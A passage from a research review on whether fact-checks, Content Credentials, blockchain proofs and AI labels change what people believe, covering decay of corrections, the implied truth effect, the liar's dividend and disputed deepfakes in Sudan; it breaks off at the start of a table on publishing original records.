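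The 2020 election experiments also provide weaker evidence of lasting effects than first reported. Coppock and colleagues originally reported that 66 per cent of the effect remained after a week and 50 per cent after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, published after researchers reran the whole analysis, replaces these figures with 48.9 and 34.3 per cent. The two-week figure has an interval from −7 to 76 per cent, and the errata withdraw the claim that effects are still detectable then. Of the six issues the researchers followed for that long, only one still showed an effect, which had hardly faded.

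| Study | Time since the fact-check | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Wood, three countries | about two weeks | 40% |
| *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* | two weeks | 39% |
| Coppock and colleagues, corrected figures | one week | 48.9% |
| Coppock and colleagues, corrected figures | more than two weeks | 34.3%, may be zero |
| Horvath and colleagues | 16 days on average | a fifth at most, may be zero |

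*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (*Journal of Communication*, February 2026) reports two further experiments with 6,983 people in all. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects had largely faded within two weeks. The second experiment randomly varied the time between the fact-check and the follow-up question, which is better than simply recording when people answer, since those who reply promptly may differ from those who reply later. Some participants also received "accuracy reminders", prompts that bring the correction back to mind, and these made the effect last significantly longer.

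This suggests that much of the fading is forgetting. People who rejected the fact-check would not have changed their beliefs in the first place, and reminding them of it should not help much. Horvath and colleagues explain their own result similarly, saying that people return to their earlier beliefs as they forget the correction. A perfectly rational reader who remembered everything would show no decay, because evidence doesn't become weaker with age. A mediocre fact-check that readers see three times may therefore be more useful to a publisher than a good one they see once, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

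In the *Journal of Communication* experiments, the false claim did not seem to leave durable "belief echoes", the effects that misinformation can still have after people accept a correction.

### Does the change spread to wider beliefs?

*The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections* (Carey, Chun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a fact-check changes beliefs beyond the claim it corrects. The claim concerned Arizona's November 2022 election for governor, in which the Democrat Katie Hobbs narrowly beat the Republican Kari Lake. Ballot-printing faults had disrupted voting in Maricopa County, and Lake and her allies falsely claimed they were part of a conspiracy to suppress votes in conservative areas. In December 2022 the researchers showed half of a national sample of 2,896 Americans a fact-check adapted from the Associated Press, and the other half an article about birdwatching.

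The fact-check reduced belief that only conservative areas had had problems, by 0.27 points on a four-point scale (d of about 0.26). It had a smaller effect on belief that Hobbs was not the rightful winner, reducing it by 0.06 points. Over half of the comparison group already strongly rejected the second claim, and the fact-check did not address it as directly. In a follow-up survey in late January 2023, the first effect had shrunk to 0.11 points and the second was no longer detectable.

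The fact-check did not change wider beliefs about the elections. People who had read it were no more confident that votes had been counted accurately in 2022 or 2020, and they did not give lower estimates of how much fraud there had been. The data were precise enough to rule out a gain in confidence of more than about 0.01 points on the four-point scale for the 2022 election and 0.02 for the 2020 one. More than half of the participants had already given the highest possible confidence rating, which limits how far the average could rise, but the researchers found no sign that the less confident half responded differently.

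Perhaps the fact-check should not have changed these wider views. It covered only where the faults in one county occurred, so its likelihood ratio for national fraud is probably close to 1. Carey and colleagues allow for this explanation. They also suggest that people don't connect the two questions, but answer each with whatever comes to mind. Their experiment can't separate these possibilities. They add that a national sample may not have cared much about Arizona.

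Broader corrections have done better. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022), in *Fact-checking Trump's election lies can improve confidence*, showed people six fact-checks, three about American elections in general and three about particular states. Confidence in the 2020 election rose, mainly among Democrats and independents, but the fact-checks did not affect voting. In the United States and Brazil, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues tested two kinds of messages against claims of widespread fraud. Some came from credible people speaking against their own side's interest, and others explained in advance how election security works and warned of false claims to come. In the United States, both kinds raised confidence and reduced belief in fraud, and the effects of the advance warnings lasted somewhat longer. A later section discusses *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans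 Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), which studied a far more intensive course of election information.

Support for politicians is also hard to change. Nyhan, Porter and others found that fact-checks of Donald Trump's statements in the 2016 campaign made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of his supporters, but did not change how people felt about him. In the 2020 experiments, fact-checks changed ratings of the people and groups concerned by 0.80 points out of 100, about a thirteenth of their effect on belief. The published article gave a figure of less than a quarter of a point because of a programming error, according to the errata.

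Fact-checks may reduce support for a politician only past some threshold. *Does truth matter to voters?* reports an Australian experiment in which researchers corrected some of a politician's statements, confirmed others and varied the mix. Support for the politician fell only when corrections outnumbered confirmations. It is sensible for a voter to change their mind about a candidate after four false statements but not after one, and experiments with a single fact-check can't detect such a threshold.

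Correcting false claims can also make people doubt true ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who rated true and false claims after seeing realistic social media posts. Existing strategies, including fact-checking, lowered belief in both. By contrast, Altay and colleagues found that their short comments barely changed ratings of true posts or of false posts that nobody had corrected. Their comments may have been too weak to have side effects.

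## Do signed records and blockchain proofs make images and documents more believable?

A fact-check works only if readers trust the fact-checker's judgement. Signed records and blockchain proofs are meant to reduce that dependence, because anyone with the right software can check them and should get the same answer. But these checks apply to the file, and readers usually want to know whether the claim someone makes with it is true.

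### What a hash, a signature and a timestamp prove

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one pixel of a photograph gives a completely different one. Cryptographers designed the calculation so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code. Suppose an Airbnb host sends the company the hash of a photograph in March and the photograph itself in June. Airbnb can recalculate the hash to confirm that the photograph has not changed since March. The hash does not show who took the photograph or whether it was already misleading in March.

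A digital signature links a file to a person, organisation or device. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that anyone may see. Their software hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the file, and a match proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. A company called a certificate authority connects the key to a name by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to the BBC, for example, or to a particular model of camera. Readers therefore rely on that company, and on the signer to have kept the key secret. The signer may not be the author, since anyone can sign a photograph they found online.

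A signer can write any date into a file, so proof of when it existed has to come from someone else. A timestamping service can provide it by adding the time to the hash and signing both. So can a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. Antsipava, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Blockchain-Based Authenticity Disclosures Increase Consumer Trust in Online Advertising?* that the computers in the network must agree on each new entry and that nobody can overwrite an old one. Someone who puts a photograph's hash on the ledger can later show that the photograph existed by the time of the entry. However, the photograph may already have been old by then, and a forger can timestamp a forgery in the same way.

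A blockchain reduces the need to trust whoever keeps the records, but people still have to trust whoever creates them. Antsipava and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify advertisers' identities before the advertisers add anything to the ledger. That would help, but people would again have to trust an authority.

### How a Content Credentials record works

Content Credentials combine these tools. Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, in *Media Provenance*, a 2024 paper from the BBC and the industry group Media Cluster Norway, describe four steps in making a record:

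1. The signer, such as a camera, an editing program or a newsroom, makes statements about the picture, for example when and where someone took it and what it shows.
2. If the picture comes from an earlier version or combines several pictures, the software adds links to the records of those.
3. The software adds a hash of the picture, which ties the record to that picture.
4. The software signs all of this with the signer's private key.

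The finished record is called a "manifest", and an edited picture can have several, one for each stage. The software stores the manifest inside the image file, or puts it online and leaves a link in the file. In October 2023, Leica began selling the first consumer camera that adds manifests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and Adobe's programs and some AI image generators now add them too.

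The record is often lost before it reaches the reader. Screenshots, format conversion and most methods of uploading remove it. C2PA acknowledges that its design can reveal tampering with the record, or manifest, but can't stop someone from deleting it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61 per cent of test uploads with standard signals of AI involvement received a label. The platforms commonly stripped the signals after upload. One remedy is to hide an identification number in the image as an invisible watermark, so that software can find the original manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), recommends combining manifests with such watermarks.

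If the manifest survives, software checks the certificate, the links and the hashes. C2PA recommends showing the result in up to four levels of detail, starting with a small icon. The record can be intact, incomplete or invalid. It is incomplete if someone edited the picture with a program that does not support the standard, which is usually innocent, and invalid if someone has tampered with it.

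A valid record can contain false statements, so how far to trust a record depends on who signed it, as Young and colleagues note. In the BBC's trial, for example, journalists at BBC Verify check pictures of news events sent in by the public. They compare the location and weather with other sources and look for earlier copies online. The BBC then puts an account of these checks in the signed record. The signature proves that the account is the BBC's, but a reader who distrusts the BBC has little reason to be reassured.

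### Where the standard falls short

C2PA claims that conforming software can detect tampering with the record and changes to the protected part of the file. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the specifications and the software built on them, and concluded that neither goal is met. They also found three other goals unmet that they consider essential: the camera and the checking software should agree on the time of signing, different checking programs should agree with each other, and software should detect a change to any part of the file.

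Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The signing standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, out of concern for users' privacy.

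Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores a photograph's location outside the protected part of the file. Researchers changed one photograph's location, and a conforming tool displayed the false one without a warning. They could also replace a timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Genuine files can also fail verification. A picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

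Golaszewski and colleagues blame the way C2PA has combined its components, not the underlying cryptography, which they call "battle tested". Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on the credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence yet. Young and colleagues agree in part. They say a conventional offline camera cannot produce high-confidence records without secure hardware inside it, and suggest showing the public only high-confidence results.

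Valid credentials still have some value, since most people who sign a photograph have probably not hacked the camera. But in a serious dispute, where someone has a motive to forge, readers should give them less weight than the word "verified" suggests.

### Two experiments with readers

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain nine posts in a mock Twitter feed, first without Content Credentials and then with them. Each time, participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted the picture or video as a source of reliable information and how much they agreed with a claim about it. Five posts were honest, two were fakes that combined several pictures, and two used unedited media with a false claim.

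The credentials worked best against the combined fakes, where people could see the original pictures. Belief in the false claims fell by 0.92 points for the fake on a lifestyle topic and by 0.82 points for those on national topics.

The credentials did not help in the same way with unedited pictures. For unedited lifestyle pictures, belief in the claims rose by 0.21 points on average, but people's answers got no closer to the truth overall, so belief in false claims must have risen about as much as belief in true ones. One of the unedited pictures was a genuine photograph in which a meteor seemed to fall into a volcano, although it probably landed about 10 kilometres away. An intact record probably made this photograph look more reliable, which made people more likely to believe its false caption.

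About half the participants saw a feed in which some records were incomplete or invalid. The researchers did not explain these terms, to imitate how platforms usually introduce new labels.

| Record attached to the post | Change in belief, honest posts | Change in belief, deceptive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed where all were intact | +0.02 (may be zero) | −0.35 |
| Intact, in a feed with some flawed records | +0.20 | −0.25 |
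| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

The rows contain different posts, so comparing people who saw the same post with different records is a cleaner test. An invalid record on an honest news article lowered belief by 1.16 points more than an intact one did, and an incomplete record on another honest article lowered it by 0.43 points more. These comparisons are also more reliable than those between the two rounds, where people may have changed their answers because they took a second look or guessed the study's purpose. Still, the result for honest posts rests on two news articles.

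Feng and colleagues think people confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. One participant thought the icon had changed colour because of a problem with the image, when it indicated a problem with the record. Others asked for green, amber and red labels to show what they could trust. Yet participants rated their understanding of the labels at 4.11 out of 5 on average.

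How much an incomplete record should lower belief depends on how common such records are. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that a picture is honest, which is odds of 4 to 1. If few programs support the standard, perhaps 60 per cent of honest pictures and 80 per cent of deceptive ones have incomplete records. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, which lowers the odds to 3 to 1, so the reader should still be 75 per cent sure. If nearly all programs support it, the figures might be 5 and 50 per cent, and the reader should be only 29 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but they show why an incomplete record should lower belief only slightly now, and perhaps a lot once most programs support the standard. An invalid record is better evidence of bad intent, though not necessarily by the person who took the picture. Feng and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately damage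 the records of honest pictures to discredit them. Young and colleagues class this as a "reversal" attack, which makes authentic content look synthetic or the other way round.

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with a more encouraging result. In late 2024, 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway each saw previews of three articles from a trusted outlet in their country, such as BBC News, and three from a less trusted one, such as *The Sun*. The pictures had no label, a Content Credentials logo, a label with details such as the photographer, date and place, or a full panel that also described how the outlet had verified the picture and what edits it had made.

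| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The figures are gains over no label on seven-point scales. Trattner and colleagues do not give the gains in standard deviations, but their standard errors imply that trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which would make the gain from the full panel about 0.3 standard deviations. The results were similar when they compared each person's trust in the outlet before and after seeing the articles. The logo alone did not raise trust in the American outlets, much as Twitter's check mark made little difference to messages from unfamiliar accounts.

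A gain of half a point in trust is large compared with the effects of most badges, but several features of the design probably made it larger than it would be on a real news site. The labels were prominent, which Trattner and colleagues acknowledge probably amplified the effect, and early adopters have preferred smaller ones. Two of the three articles from each outlet covered neutral topics such as finance and economics, where readers had little reason to resist, and the third was only slightly polarising. No label showed a problem, so the experiment could not produce the harm that Feng and colleagues found.

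Nobody in the experiment had to check a signature. When the researchers could not find real details about a picture, they wrote some themselves, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a detailed and reassuring caption, which a dishonest outlet could also write. The full panel also included a statement that the outlet had verified the picture. That is a claim about journalism as well as provenance, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

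The researchers asked how much people trusted the outlet in general and how credible they found its pictures, but not whether they believed the articles. The gain in trust disappeared once the researchers accounted for how credible people found the pictures. They take this to mean that better opinions of the pictures led to more trust in the outlet. But people answered both questions in the same part of the survey, and trust in an outlet may equally improve opinions of its pictures.

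Less trusted outlets gained slightly more than trusted ones, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail, or 0.16 points between no label and the full panel. Trattner and colleagues think these outlets had more room to improve. The difference was only just statistically significant, even with more than 6,000 people, and it is far too small to close the gap of about one point between the two kinds of outlet.

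Both teams had links to promoters of the standard. Feng's co-authors included employees of Adobe and the BBC, two of the organisations behind C2PA, so their finding that the labels can harm honest media is more persuasive. Trattner and colleagues received funding through Project Reynir, which promotes Content Credentials in Norwegian newsrooms. An independent replication would be useful, though the funding is no reason to dismiss their data, which they have shared.

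The BBC's own research had less clear results. Bevan and colleagues describe a survey of 200 people and interviews with 15, and report a "primarily neutral impact on trust", with some increases. People who did not use the BBC trusted its content more when they saw provenance information, whereas Trattner and colleagues found slightly larger effects on the credibility of images among an outlet's regular users. Without provenance information, people in the BBC's tests trusted pictures taken by the public most, then stock images, then the news organisation's own, but with it they trusted all three equally.

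Trattner and colleagues also cite an internal BBC study in which Content Credentials increased trust among 83 per cent of participants and 96 per cent found them useful. They note that the study was not peer reviewed and covered only one outlet. Its findings are hard to reconcile with the neutral result, and people can like a label without being persuaded by it. When LeeYouk asked 15 people to assess posts with detailed records of how their creators had used AI, participants who viewed the disclosure favourably did not consistently trust the content.

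More detail does not always raise trust either. LeeYouk cites an experiment in which detailed notes about a newsroom's use of AI made readers check sources more but trust the news less, even though they had asked for detail. The labels in Trattner's study instead described a photographer, a date and a place. Readers seem to react to the information disclosed as well as to the openness of whoever discloses it.

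### Blockchain proofs

There is much less evidence on blockchain proofs. *The New York Times* worked with IBM on a project that used a blockchain to record the history of news photographs and help readers see where they came from. According to Nieman Lab, the team did user research and built prototypes. This work helps with design, but it is not a controlled test of whether such records change what readers believe.

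Francis, Barwulor and colleagues (2024), in *Usable News Authentication*, ran an experiment with 160 Americans. Each participant read a Reuters story about storms in California, then reread it with a tool that showed its publisher and editing history and reported that every check had passed. They did the same with a story about an earthquake in Indonesia, but this time the tool reported that every check had failed. Both events were real. The tool showed its results either as a technical log, like those used for cryptocurrencies, or as simple symbols, and either on the article's page or on a separate site.

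| Display | Change in trust when checks passed | Change in trust when checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Log, same page | +0.42 | −0.75 |
| Log, separate site | 0 | −0.78 |
| Symbols, same page | +0.22 (may be chance) | −0.30 (may be chance) |
| Symbols, separate site | +0.46 | −0.88 |

The table gives changes in standard deviations of people's individual changes, so the figures are not directly comparable with a d between two groups. Failed checks lowered trust more than successful ones raised it, which fits the result for invalid records in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. This may be partly because people already trusted the articles, leaving little room for a gain. Everyone saw the passed checks on the storm story and the failed ones on the earthquake story, so differences between the stories could also explain some of the gap.

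Francis and colleagues consider symbols on the article's page the most effective design, because people who saw them still rated the article as fairly accurate and trustworthy after the checks had failed. That is a strange measure of success, since perhaps these readers did not notice the warning. The story was true, so they were right to trust it, but the experiment did not test whether they would also have trusted a false one.

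The experiment also can't show what the blockchain contributed, because all four versions used one and no group saw the same information without it. Antsipava and colleagues made that comparison with advertisements. They first explained fake advertising to Dutch Instagram users, and described the notices to those who would later see one. Two weeks later they showed each person an ad for Nike trainers. Some saw no notice, and some saw one stating only that the brand had published the ad. Others saw a notice explaining that a blockchain held a record of the ad, and some of these notices added that they could therefore trust it.

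The 404 people in the final sample rated the ad's credibility at 4.90 out of 7 without a notice, 5.03 with a blockchain notice and 5.25 with a plain brand notice. The 0.13-point difference between the blockchain notice and no notice was not statistically significant. Given the group sizes, the true effect could be between about −0.14 and 0.40 points, so a modest benefit is still possible. A second experiment, with Google search ads, also found no benefit.

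The plain notice was easier to understand than the blockchain notices (rated 5.74 against 5.07), and people who saw it liked the ad more. Antsipava and colleagues conclude that it helped because it was understandable. A technically stronger guarantee may persuade people less if they can't see what it guarantees. But Nike is a famous brand and the ad was genuine, so participants may have had few doubts for any notice to remove. Nobody saw a fake ad, so the experiment did not test whether a blockchain notice helps people tell real ads from fake ones.

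The evidence from these controlled studies is therefore thin, and none of it comes from a real dispute over a record. Francis and colleagues measured whether people found news articles believable, accurate and trustworthy, and Antsipava and colleagues measured opinions of an ad and a brand. Neither team measured purchases or the intention to buy, which presumably matter to advertisers.

Companies already use blockchains to support claims about sustainability and to certify luxury goods, and the European Union may use them for its planned Digital Product Passports. Antsipava and colleagues write that nobody had tested whether such guarantees work on consumers. We can conclude little from their results, or from those on news articles, about other proposed uses, such as tracing food, tracking donations to charity, and keeping land or court records.

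For food in particular, it matters whether a study measures belief or purchase intention. A shopper may pay more for coffee with a blockchain label because the label suggests a careful company, without having any view on where the beans came from. Another may believe the record and still buy the cheaper coffee. A study of purchase intention would count the first shopper as convinced and the second as doubtful.

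## What do people conclude about evidence that carries no proof?

When a photograph has no signature, a headline has no fact-check or a company has no published audit, readers have to guess why the proof is missing. Economists have a theory about what readers should infer.

### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. Both concluded that if proof costs sellers little and buyers can check it, buyers should treat silence as bad news, so almost every seller will disclose.

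Suppose an auditor gives many companies a safety score from 1 to 5, with equal numbers at each score. A company can publish its score for free but can't alter it, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If no company published, customers would expect the average, 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent companies have a 1, 2 or 3. Customers now expect an average of 2, so companies with a 3 gain by publishing. The remaining silent companies average 1.5, so those with a 2 publish too. Only companies with a 1 have no reason to publish, and customers are right to treat every silent company as a 1. Economists call this process "unravelling".

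Silence unravels completely only if customers know that every company has a score and could show it. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) includes a small chance in its model that proof never reaches the public, to prevent this. In the example, if one published score in ten gets lost, customers should expect a score of 1.7 from a company they have heard nothing from, and every company with a 2 or more still publishes. If half get lost, customers should expect about 2.6, so companies with a 2 do better by keeping quiet. Some silent companies have good scores that went missing, and customers can't tell which.

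### What people do in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game. A sender with private information could reveal it or stay silent, and a receiver had to act on what they heard. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Senders decided how much to withhold based on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average, so their silence was partly a sensible response to trusting receivers.

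Other researchers have found that unravelling also fails outside the laboratory, for nutrition labels on food and hygiene grades in restaurants. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) compares verifiable and unverifiable messages in the same game. The receiver guessed which of two states was true, and the sender earned money only if the receiver guessed one particular state. The sender could tell the truth or send a message that proved nothing, and could also lie when messages were unverifiable. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed more information when messages were verifiable.

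Fréchette and colleagues also varied how firmly senders had to commit to a reporting policy before learning the truth. Someone who owns a photograph usually has little commitment, because they decide whether to show it after seeing what is in it. With little commitment, senders with verifiable messages revealed less than the theory predicts. With full commitment, verifiability should in theory make no difference, because a sender could promise to admit bad news just often enough that silence still persuades the receiver. In practice verifiability still helped, apparently because some senders behaved as if they had made no commitment.

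In both experiments, people learned less from silence than they could have according to the theorem. This helps people with something to hide, but it also protects honest people who have no proof.

### Headlines without a warning

Fact-checkers who use warning labels decide which claims go unmarked. Suppose a feed contains 100 headlines, half of them false, and fact-checkers correctly assess 20 true and 20 false ones. If they label only the false ones, 80 headlines have no label, and 50 of those are true. A reader who knew this should be 62.5 per cent confident in an unlabelled headline, up from 50. If the fact-checkers also label the 20 true ones, 60 headlines have no label, 30 of them true, and the reader's confidence should return to 50 per cent.

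Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, proved a general version of this result and tested it in two experiments. In 2017 they asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For about half the participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was then using. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without the warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This rise, called the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the effect of the warning.

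Because belief in true headlines also rose, and half of the false ones had a warning, people became slightly better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. But on these figures, belief in false headlines would rise on average if fact-checkers labelled fewer than about a quarter of them. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at a third, which fits the larger effects in their second experiment. They say the implied truth effect may be smaller if people think fact-checkers leave most headlines unchecked.

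In the second experiment, run in 2019, researchers asked 1,568 people whether they would share each headline. This time they stamped most of the false headlines "FALSE" in red. They told participants how the stamps worked, including that a headline without one might be true or unchecked. For a third group, they also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE".

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
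|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The table shows the share of headlines that people would consider sharing. The "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the theory predicts. Participants also understood missing stamps better. When there were only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3 per cent thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0 per cent when there were both kinds of stamp.

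However, the bottom row shows a drop in sharing that the theory does not predict. If a missing stamp means only that nobody has checked, people should share a true headline without one as often as they did when no headlines had stamps. Instead, sharing fell from 40.9 to 35.2 per cent. Pennycook and colleagues think something besides perceived accuracy influenced sharing, and people may have preferred to pass on a story with a visible endorsement. I would not assume belief fell by the same amount, because the experiment didn't measure it.

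The corrections in Facebook comments that Altay and colleagues tested did not make other claims seem true, perhaps because a stranger's comment doesn't suggest that someone is checking the whole feed, whereas a platform's label might.

### Pictures without an AI label

Several governments now want AI-made images to carry labels. A label describes how an image was made, not whether the claim attached to it is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people distinguish the two. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-made images, and asked whether each claim was true. One group saw no labels, one correct labels, and one labels that were sometimes wrong.

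Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images. People correctly judged these claims false 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not. But they became worse at spotting false claims with human-made images, which had no label unless someone had applied one by mistake. The researchers' statistical model implies that accuracy on these claims fell by about three percentage points, roughly as much as it rose on false claims with AI images.

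The same model implies that people also recognised true claims with AI images as true about five percentage points less often. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than those who did not, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers had too few real posts that made true claims with AI images, so they created most of these claims by rewriting the captions of false posts.

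The third group's answers were similar, so people relied on labels even when some were wrong. The third group did worse than the second on false claims with AI images, some of which had no label. Labels depend on the maker's honesty, data that survives in the file or an imperfect detector, so a forger who avoids being labeled benefits from looking authentic.

People also interpret a label in light of the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who told people that some Airbnb host profiles were AI-written, although humans had written them all. This lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. When all the items come from the same kind of source, a label doesn't help people choose between them, so they have little reason to trust any one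 of them less.

### Real evidence that people call fake

The more people hear about fakes, the easier it is for someone to dismiss a genuine record. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage this gives dishonest people the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that measured it with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about, or in some cases watched, one of four real political scandals. They then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story fake news or a deepfake (a realistic AI forgery).

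Some responses stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others blamed political opponents. Both raised support for the politician across party lines when the evidence was a written report. They did better than an apology or silence, and at least as well as a plain denial. They mostly failed when the evidence was a video, although blaming opponents worked in one of the two studies that used video. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

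It is less clear that the lies made people doubt the evidence. Schiff and colleagues expected support to rise because belief in the scandal would fall, but the results on belief were mixed and depended on how they asked. General trust in the media did not fall. Some participants may have accepted that the scandal happened and still welcomed a reason to stand by the politician. The results for video are probably less reassuring now, because convincing fakes have become much easier to make since the study.

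By early 2026, people were dismissing real footage even when no politician had called it fake. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, many commenters insisted that AI had made a video of his earlier encounter with agents, according to Poynter (2026), a journalism institute. Journalists also hesitated over a photograph that Donald Trump posted of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in handcuffs, because earlier AI-manipulated posts had made it hard to believe. *The New York Times* found that AI detectors helped little. In late January the White House had shared an altered picture of an arrested protester, with added tears and darker skin. It is sensible to doubt an unproved image from a source that has published altered ones, even when the image turns out to be real.

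### The case of Sudan

Such doubt can go far even when few actual deepfakes are in circulation, as it did in Sudan. War broke out there in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) describes a rumour, spread by supporters of the army early in the war, that Hemedti was dead and all later footage of him was fake. Some said the footage showed a robot or a twin. AI detection tools indicated that the footage was not AI-made, but notable politicians repeated the rumour.

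The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about it. Of the 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing of his death, 52.6 per cent believed the video was real. The other 47.4 per cent distrusted it or were unsure.

A politician who tried the same defence had much less success. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him and two other men was an AI fake, though investigations showed it was authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X and judged that 91.4 per cent distrusted it and 1.9 per cent trusted it. Many people argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. Others said they had long known what kind of man he was.

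Mohamed compared these replies with 106 replies to an actual deepfake, a recording from March 2024 in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of the replies to the deepfake, 82.1 per cent distrusted the post and 9.4 per cent trusted it. Only about a tenth of the reasons people gave for their distrust were about AI, while 37 per cent were about the person who had posted the recording. Some people accepted it as real and defended what al-Burhan seemed to say. People therefore generally got the right answer in both cases, but often without examining the recording.

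Mohamed mainly blames motivated reasoning, but Sudan's media have also given people good reasons for distrust. The study can't show which matters more. Popular replies on X are not a representative sample of Sudanese opinion, and someone who attacks a post may object to its politics rather than doubt its authenticity. The survey is better evidence that doubt about real footage was widespread, though it doesn't show what caused that doubt.

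### True evidence in a half-verified world

Signed records are meant to protect genuine evidence from being dismissed. Poynter's article argues that once provenance data become normal, people will take their absence as a reason to be sceptical. This is the logic of Grossman and Milgrom, and it puts anyone who has true evidence but no proof at a disadvantage.

As with incomplete Content Credentials, the disadvantage for records without proof should depend on how many true records come with proof. Suppose again that a reader is 80 per cent confident in a picture before looking for a signature, and that false pictures never carry a valid one. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and forgers do sometimes obtain valid signatures.

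| Share of true pictures that arrive with proof | Confidence in a picture without proof |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 4% |

People may already penalise evidence for lacking proof more than today's low adoption justifies. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, incomplete Content Credentials lowered belief in honest posts. In another, by Pennycook and colleagues, true headlines without a stamp were shared less. If adoption were high, a large penalty would be right on average but badly wrong for some people.

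Honest people can lack proof for many reasons. Few cameras and phones can sign pictures, platforms and screenshots often remove the signed record, and a record that reveals a phone's serial number could endanger a whistleblower.

These reasons apply to some people more often than to others. A news agency may sign 90 per cent of its pictures, while witnesses with old phones in a war zone sign 10 per cent of theirs. A reader who applies the agency's rate to the witnesses will be 29 per cent confident in an unsigned picture when 78 per cent is justified. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends seeking corroboration through an independent channel before acting on an image. Witnesses without signatures can sometimes still offer that, for example through other people who saw the same event.

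## Does publishing the original record settle a dispute?

People who lack proof can sometimes produce it later, as when a president publishes his birth certificate or officials recheck paper ballots by hand. Such records bear directly on the disputed question, so they should be harder to dismiss than a badge or a label. But opinion may change for other reasons after a record comes out, and only some studies had a control group that could rule them out.

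| Record | What researchers compared | Control group |
|---|---|---|
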